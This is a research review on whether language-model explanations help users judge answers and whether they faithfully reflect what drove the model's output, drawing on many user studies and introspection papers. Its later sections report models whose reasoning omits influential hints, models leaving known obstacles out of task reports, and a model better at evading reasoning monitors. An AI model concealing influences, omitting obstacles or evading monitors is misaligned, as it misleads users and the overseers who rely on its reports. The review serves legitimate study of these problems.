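For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from Theta, a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links to sources, in every combination. The researchers didn't tell participants how often Theta was right.

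The table shows how often people accepted its answers, with discrimination and the share of correct decisions calculated from those figures.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
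| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones, and a person who followed their instincts would do worse than chance.

Kim and colleagues report that explanations increased people's acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5, with no significant difference between the two increases. Links to sources had significantly different effects on the two, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

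The explanations also made people surer of their mistakes. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised participants' average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%, which is some evidence against the hope that explanation leads to conversation.

It is less clear why sources helped, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, though. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suggest that participants responded more to the credibility of the sources than to their contents, which could explain why sources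 made people more likely to accept right answers. Reading the sources probably helped too, because credibility alone should also have made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and they became less likely to. Nearly all of Theta's sources were accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that real products sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims or do not exist, and such links could make matters worse.

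An explanation may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' data, people opened links slightly less often when they had an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues tested the effect with 208 people who judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts and could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Participants used the documents less often when they also had a prose explanation, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. They still named the documents as the most useful information. In an early trial, participants were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task from judging the claim to judging whether to use the AI's verdict.

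Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Even if the contradictions did lower acceptance, the result is only partly reassuring. One rough division is enough to find the contradiction about Brazil, yet the acceptance rate for the three answers was only slightly below the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation.

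### Length and confidence

Kim and colleagues kept their explanations to a single paragraph. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's own. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were a reasonable guide to how often the model was right, but users normally don't see them.

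The 301 participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, their estimates were too high and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did. The explanations therefore left out information the model contained about which of its answers to doubt.

Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants had no way of knowing this, and someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions would expect more. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, however. In a second experiment with short, medium and long explanations, longer explanations made participants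 more confident but did not make the answers more accurate.

The second experiment also varied the wording, so that explanations opened with low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording gave them real information about how likely an answer was to be right, which the gradual typing of Liao and Sundar's chatbot did not.

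People can also be overconfident about their own performance, even when a language model's help improves it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered logic questions with a language model's help. In the first experiment, the 246 participants scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

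### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

Because a language model gives its answer and its reasons together, it is hard to tell which influenced the user. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two by showing the answer before the explanation. Their 27 participants, all master's students in technical subjects, solved puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had affected the AI's output.

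| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved participants' accuracy, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. The explanation also did not help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

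In a second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles in five groups of 20. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from each other. Cohen and colleagues also measured **error recovery**, the share of the AI's mistakes that a participant replaced with the correct answer. This is a stricter test than rejecting a wrong answer, because participants also had to find the right one among eight options. The group with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, and a group that saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The difference among the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). These two groups also used different AI models, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each condition, so some errors may have been easier to spot.

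The result was very different for verbal logic. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten questions like those on the US law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had chosen six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it got wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
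| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is some of the best evidence for written explanations. People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, which persuasion alone cannot do. They scored well above the model's own 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

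The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 people, but the gap in accuracy is too large to dismiss (p < 0.001). The evidence on error recovery is slightly less reliable because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

The researchers offer several reasons why the two tasks might differ. A puzzle-solver has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture, whereas a reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument. The tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle explanations, had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in an earlier check, and the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many shapes there were.

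Another possible reason is that the researchers gave the models different instructions for the two tasks. For the puzzles they asked for the logic behind the best choice, but for verbal logic they asked for a sentence or two on how *each* of the four options related to the argument. Participants in the verbal logic group therefore received notes on the answers the model had rejected, including the right one whenever the model was wrong. They could use those notes to solve the question regardless of which option the model had picked. If this is what helped, the experiment supports giving people material for every answer more than it supports explaining the AI's choice. But the researchers changed the task, the model and the kind of explanation at once, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

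The probabilities helped little with verbal logic, which Cohen and colleagues plausibly attribute to ChatGPT-5 often giving very high probabilities to wrong answers. The researchers had asked the model to state its confidence because they could not access its internal probabilities. A stated probability is only as useful as its match with how often the model is right, and the same is true of the cautious wording that worked for Steyvers and colleagues.

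### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues tested directly whether people judge better when they see both sides. High school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied these subjects but could rarely solve such problems, so they had to depend on whatever text came with the answer. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgment.

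There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots usually display. A fourth read an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a different model wrote afterwards. The fifth read reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Discrimination | False trust | Correct judgments |
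|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% | 58% |
| Reasons for | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace did just as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation, both at telling right answers from wrong ones and on correct judgments. They also accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support. They conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations were "persuasive but not informative". They also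 state in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group with no explanation.

In Palod and colleagues' significance tests, people with two-sided explanations made more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), but not significantly more than people who saw the trace (p = 0.933). The first result is fragile, because it comes from one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.0125. A simpler comparison of the two groups' accuracy gives a difference of 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Palod and colleagues did not test the trace against the answer alone, but the result would probably have been similarly borderline, since the trace group's accuracy was almost identical to the two-sided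 group's.

People who read the two-sided explanation accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who read only the reasons in favour (p = 0.017). The two-sided explanation's advantage over the trace and the bare answer on this measure was not significant.

The trace and the two-sided explanation therefore differ mainly in how often they lead people to accept an answer. People shown the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers and about 7 points more of the wrong ones than people shown the two-sided explanation. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and those with two-sided explanations 66%. A user might still prefer the two-sided explanation if accepting a wrong answer would do them serious harm.

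The paper's worked example shows how two-sided text can lower acceptance without identifying a mistake. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, get a sign wrong or forget to halve the result. These errors are possible in any solution of the problem, and the text attributes none of them to R1. A careful reader could use the list to check the working, but a less careful one may just become more doubtful, which helps when the answer is wrong and hurts when it is right.

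*Adjust for Trust* (2025) addresses this risk. It cites earlier studies in which users overrelied less on an AI's answer when given reasons against it than when given reasons for it. It proposes giving the reasons against when the user's trust is high, when she is most likely to accept an answer without thinking. It aims to reduce overreliance without an equal increase in underreliance, which is also a fair standard for any two-sided explanation.

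Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanation, which a different model had written afterwards, was rated helpful most often, at 83%, and the real reasoning trace least often, at 56.5%. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were right. They may have called a trace helpful because it had convinced them. Most answers that followed a confusing trace were wrong, so the confusion sometimes served as a warning.

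### Formats that people prefer

Developers can present the same reasoning in many ways, such as by numbering the steps, beginning with a plan or dividing a problem into smaller ones. More structure might make the reasoning easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats with 50 participants. They used GPT-5 to generate the text for problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and kept only the problems it answered correctly in every format. They then inserted one error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the texts. Participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong.

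| Format | Preferred overall | Sound text wrongly faulted | Flawed step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts, with the majority answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

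Plain step-by-step reasoning was best for checking on both counts, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. With the plan, participants found the flawed step only 57% of the time. A sensible-looking plan may have reassured them that the work below it was sound, or it may just have given them more text to search.

Lim and colleagues stress the mismatch between what people liked and what helped them. That mismatch is real for the format with a plan, but in the overall vote, that format and plain steps differed by only two votes. Participants were also partly right about their own needs, since more of them named plain steps than any other format when asked which made errors easiest to detect.

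The percentages are also based on few judgments. Each participant checked one text in each format, so each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and flawed texts. A difference in false alarm rates such as that between 7.7% and 20.8% could be due to a few people's answers. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. However, participants saw all six versions of the same problem, which made comparison easier than it would be for a user who saw only one version.

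### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

Lim and colleagues' participants knew their task was to find errors, and the problems had definite answers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied moral judgments about pictured situations, which are harder to check. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

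Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and fabrications in the reasoning, and reported less trust when it contained them. This is a better result than Kim and colleagues' Brazilian example would suggest, but here the researchers explicitly asked everyone whether there was an error. People reading an answer for their own purposes are rarely asked this.

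People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (an average of 3.12 against 3.23), while trust among those who reported an error averaged 1.99. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors. Perhaps they read less critically when they agreed with the verdict, or finding an error made them agree with it less. The questions always came in the same order, with the one about errors first, and the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

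A confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with cautious wording. Trust ratings hardly changed. The percentages for reported errors appear to include responses to sound reasoning, where reporting an error is itself a mistake, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning in the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Part of the drop may therefore come from people being less inclined to object to anything. Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that the confident tone also led people to miss some real errors.

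Missing steps are also difficult because even a good explanation, following Grice's maxim of quantity, leaves out whatever the listener can fill in. Some of Park and colleagues' participants may have considered a removed step too obvious to mention, rather than carelessly overlooking it.

Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models that handle both text and pictures. As checkers, the same models found 30% to 68% of the omissions that the researchers had introduced, a smaller share than for contradictions. In a further test, telling the checker to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

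## Whether an explanation describes how the answer was reached

A language model's explanation can help someone judge an answer without describing what produced it. Helpfulness is therefore not enough to support the argument's second premise, which is that a system's explanations are true of that system.

A doctor prescribes the right antibiotic for a patient's ear infection and cites a large, well-run trial to support her choice. The trial is a good reason to believe the prescription is right, but she thought of it only when the patient asked. She chose the antibiotic out of habit, having prescribed it for every ear infection since medical school.

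Her explanation helps this patient because he can look up the trial and confirm that he has the right drug. But it misleads him about her next decision. If a new trial showed that local bacteria had become resistant, anyone who believed her explanation would expect her to change drugs, but she wouldn't. If she had said "I always prescribe this one", she would have described accurately how she chose the drug. He would have had no reason to take it, but he would have known when to get a second opinion.

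### Changing the input

Researchers can't watch a language model's habits over a career, but they can rerun it on an altered input. The usual test of faithfulness looks for something in the input that changes the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. In the loan example, it would go like this:

1. The model reads an application and recommends approval.
2. The experimenter adds a sentence saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and runs the model again.
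3. If the model now recommends refusal, the added sentence made the difference.
4. The experimenter reads the new explanation. If it cites the missed payments and leaves out the manager, it is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them.

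Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but the longer text can still leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so readers can't take length as a sign that a trace is faithful. When further training led models to exploit hints more, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

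Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models with publicly available weights, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to a user's opinion, the kind a bank officer is most likely to supply without meaning to.

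The difference between 39% and 90% in DeepSeek's models may partly reflect how each study decided what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. That variation alone is too small to explain a difference of about 50 points, but the two studies' exact rates are still not comparable.

A separate keyword count in Young's study found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A milder reading is that models write final answers in the style of a justification, which doesn't usually list what nudged the writer towards the answer. Either way, a user who reads only the answer misses information that the trace contained.

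Passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because the experimenter checks only the influence she planted. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks a wider range of influences by varying the concepts already in a question. It then compares the concepts that affect the answer most with those the explanation mentions. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, altered the reasoning trace by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the final answer stays the same when the reasoning changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. They found that answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

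Designers can also build a system so that its trace has to be what produces the answer. Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. This gives the same guarantee as MYCIN's printed rules but has a similar limit, since few open-ended questions can be translated into a program.

### Predicting the next case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints are a poor test for the most advanced models, because the hints now seldom change these models' answers. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

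They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar real case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

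**Normalised gain** = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would score 100%, and ones that made predictions worse would score below zero.

Every model's explanations improved the predictions. The gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. This is evidence for the second premise, because an explanation that carried no information about the model should not improve predictions.

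But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle was a respectable reason for the first answer, but a reader relying on it would have expected the model to continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

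Explanations were least informative about moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most informative about diabetes, where it was 42.8%. Mayne and colleagues didn't find a general pattern of models concealing social bias. When models predicted someone's income, their explanations were worse at conveying how they used education and occupation than how they used sex or race. Some of the failures reflect randomness, since nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. But randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. For one model, Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

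However, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different developer's model that had given the same answer. These replacements could not have come from the first model's own workings, yet they were roughly nine-tenths as useful. The model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from what any sensible explanation of the answer would say. Similarly, a second doctor's reasons for prescribing the antibiotic would predict the first doctor's decisions fairly well, until the first doctor's habit diverged from the evidence.

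### What users notice

Language models made the predictions in that experiment. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a variation on the question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

With explanations, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Language models doing the prediction task improved by about 15 points or more on average, so the explanations contained useful information that people didn't extract. Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a plausible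 detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

People may not try to judge whether an explanation is faithful. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, the participants who took ChatGPT's reasons as an account of how it had reached its answer were mainly those who knew little about language models. A more knowledgeable participant called that idea "provably false".

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tried to measure the effect on trust directly. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The assistant's suggestions came with different kinds of justification, including some that the researchers had told the model to make false. Participants rated each response separately, then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

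When people rated responses separately, they trusted those with fake explanations about as much as the others, but they placed the fake explanations significantly lower in the rankings. Palod and colleagues cite this as evidence that self-reported trust doesn't reflect the quality of an explanation. People using a chatbot normally see one response at a time, as in the separate ratings.

The study supports a weaker conclusion than that summary suggests. The separate ratings didn't distinguish between any of the 11 kinds of response, including those with no explanation, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. They were therefore unlikely to reveal a difference between true and false explanations. Sharma and colleagues also assumed without checking that the "genuine" explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge as a key limitation.

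The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness either. Participants had no information about how the model had chosen its headlines, so they could judge only the text. A model may write a worse explanation when it has to invent a false reason, and participants cited irrelevant information and metaphors as reasons for distrust. A fluent explanation that fit the headline would probably have ranked well even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose it. This would be consistent with Palod and colleagues' own study, where participants rated explanations written afterwards by a different model as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

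### Training models to describe themselves

If models don't reliably describe themselves, developers could train them to. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer one kind of question about themselves: if a given part of the input were removed, how would your answer change? The truth is easy to establish, because the researchers can remove that part and run the model again. Their method has four steps:

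1. They run the original model on a question with and without a hint, and record the result. Perhaps it answers A with the hint and B without it.
2. They train the model to report that result, and at the same time penalise it for changing its ordinary answers.
3. The training changes some of its ordinary answers anyway, so they run the trained model with and without the hint. Perhaps it now answers B both times.
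4. They check whether its report matches the old behaviour, which it learned from, or the new behaviour, which nobody showed it.

The reports matched the new behaviour better than the old. Where the two differed, the main model, Qwen3-8B, described its new behaviour in 79% of cases on multiple-choice questions, 82% on judgments of people's conduct, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty for changing its ordinary answers, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

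The researchers then taught a model to answer nonsense questions, without training it to explain those answers. The model correctly reported the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had seen and 79.8% of new ones. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance at predicting these effects. The result is promising for developers, who often retrain their models and would otherwise need new examples of correct explanations each time.

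The bank officer would gain less from it, because she has to name the possible influence before the model can report on it. Once she has thought of the postcode, she can delete it and run the model again. That test shows the postcode's actual effect, which the model's report only predicts. Self-reports would be most useful for influences that nobody has thought to ask about, but this training doesn't teach a model to volunteer those. Guo, Ruis and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately narrow, with each model trained and tested on a single kind of task.

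A report can be accurate and still have the wrong cause. Suppose a clerk has to report the reading of a thermometer in a bank vault but looks at the calendar instead, and writes 18 degrees in July and 12 in January. He will usually be close, but holding a match to the thermometer would expose him, because his report would not change. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for a model's version of this shortcut, in which its report relies on something correlated with the internal state it describes rather than on the state itself.

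Researchers asked models to report single internal signals, such as how strongly one artificial neuron responded to a word. These signals have exact values, so the researchers could check each report. They first compared it with the signal's natural value on new text. Then they overwrote the signal while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match.

Models given ordinary training on examples of correct reports did well on the first check, but on the second their reports of many signals were no better than chance. Tang and colleagues then also overwrote signals with random values during training and taught the models to report those values. Reports now followed the overwritten signals much more closely, and accuracy on natural signals improved slightly, especially on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The models could apply what they had learned to other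 positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

This casts some doubt on other attempts to train self-report, because most of them also reward a correct report without checking what produced it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues partly address this problem. When they altered their model's internal activity in ways that shifted its answers, its reports shifted correspondingly, with a correlation of 0.89. Tang and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee, but for reports of a neuron's activation, which are much less useful to someone like a bank officer. The officer needs a reason such as "because she missed two payments", and nobody yet knows how to overwrite a reason like that inside a model as precisely as a neuron's activation.

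### The sceptical case

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence for introspection in language models is weaker than it looks. They set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The report must also come from a representation *of* those states, as when a person notices that she is guessing. A device that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

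Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and found that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. The sentences described actions such as telling a baby that you love or hate her. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words, with no access to the model's later processing, and these did as well as the model or better. When they used groupings unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group. The model had therefore probably been classifying the sentences by their content rather than observing its own activity.

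In the second kind, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted concepts directly into the activations of Claude models, which sometimes reported the interference. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. The four open models they tested often reported interference in these trials too, even when told to distinguish it from the prompt's influence. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell what kind of thing it was. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this control on the Claude models Lindsey had used, so his result may have a different explanation.

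Tang and colleagues' two checks address the second criticism in a limited setting. A model that only detects anomalies should fail to report natural signals, because nothing about them is unusual, but their models reported both natural and overwritten signals.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the first condition. On average, models in its tests predicted features of their own behaviour, such as a particular word in a reply they had not yet written, better than other models could (p = 0.021). The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is consistent with this result. Singh and colleagues would accept that such results can show access to something beyond the input, but would add that a model may succeed by partly running through the computation it would use to answer, which doesn't require observing its own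 states.

Evidence from inside a model could narrow the disagreement. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose between options, such as washing machines that differed in noise and price, on behalf of fictional characters with hidden preferences. They never trained the models to describe these preferences. Early in training, one model's choices closely matched the intended preferences (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of the preferences matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

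Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the network that contributed to choosing with those that contributed to describing. The overlap was greater in models that described themselves accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. In principle, an auditor could use this measure to identify models whose self-reports come from the process they describe, without understanding the reports. The measure has so far worked only on models trained for this one artificial task, and overlap is not yet the separate self-monitoring that Singh and colleagues ask for.

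The bank officer needs the model's report to match its behaviour and to keep matching when the behaviour changes. A direct causal link could achieve this without any self-monitoring, so she doesn't need to settle whether the model introspects in that strong sense. The first of Singh and colleagues' conditions matters more to her in practice. If anyone could write the same explanation after reading the application, she should treat the model's explanation as an informed guess about the model.

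### Obstacles left out of the report

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks and then report on what they did, and these reports can mislead by leaving things out. According to OpenAI's system card for two of its latest models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

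Suppose the bank officer asks such a model to assess an applicant from six months of bank statements. One file won't open, and the model writes a clear assessment based on the other five without saying so. Even if every sentence is true, she will assume that the model read all six, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the problem, and she will rely on the assessment more than she should.

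OpenAI describes the omitted obstacles as known, so the models presumably had the information when they wrote their reports and left it out. The doctor's case is different if she is unaware of her own habit, because asking her to be candid would not reveal it. In Young's study, leaving hints out of the answer when they appeared in the reasoning looks like the first kind of failure, which better instructions might fix. Revealing influences that appear nowhere in the text requires tests like Turpin's or training like Tang's.

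Even an incomplete reasoning trace can be useful to a developer who monitors many of them. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a trace need not mirror a model's computation exactly, as long as signs of dangerous behaviour tend to show up in it. Those signs have to keep showing up as models change. The system card quoted by Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

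### Does calibrated trust need faithful explanations?

The second premise is false as a general claim about language models. Their explanations often leave out what changed the answer, and sometimes state principles that the models don't follow in the next case. But the explanations do carry some information about the models' behaviour, more on some subjects than others. Whether that is enough to support the argument for explanation depends on what the user is trying to decide.

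An explanation can be useful without describing how the system reached its answer if the user can check the answer directly. If a model solves an equation and shows its working, she can verify each line, whether the working came before or after the answer. A patient can likewise check the trial her doctor cites. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the written explanations that worked best were notes on every option in a logic question, which participants could compare with the question itself. An explanation used this way is an argument about the world, so it has to be sound.

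A user who can't check an answer can rely on the system's record instead, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. A patient whose doctor has been right about 500 ear infections has little need to know why. But the user can't tell from the record when antibiotic resistance has spread, or how well the system will judge an applicant unlike any the bank has lent to before. To predict what a system will do in such a case, the user needs to know what its decisions depend on, and an unfaithful explanation misstates this. It can do more harm than no explanation, because a loan officer who wrongly believes that a model relies on missed payments will stop looking for other causes.

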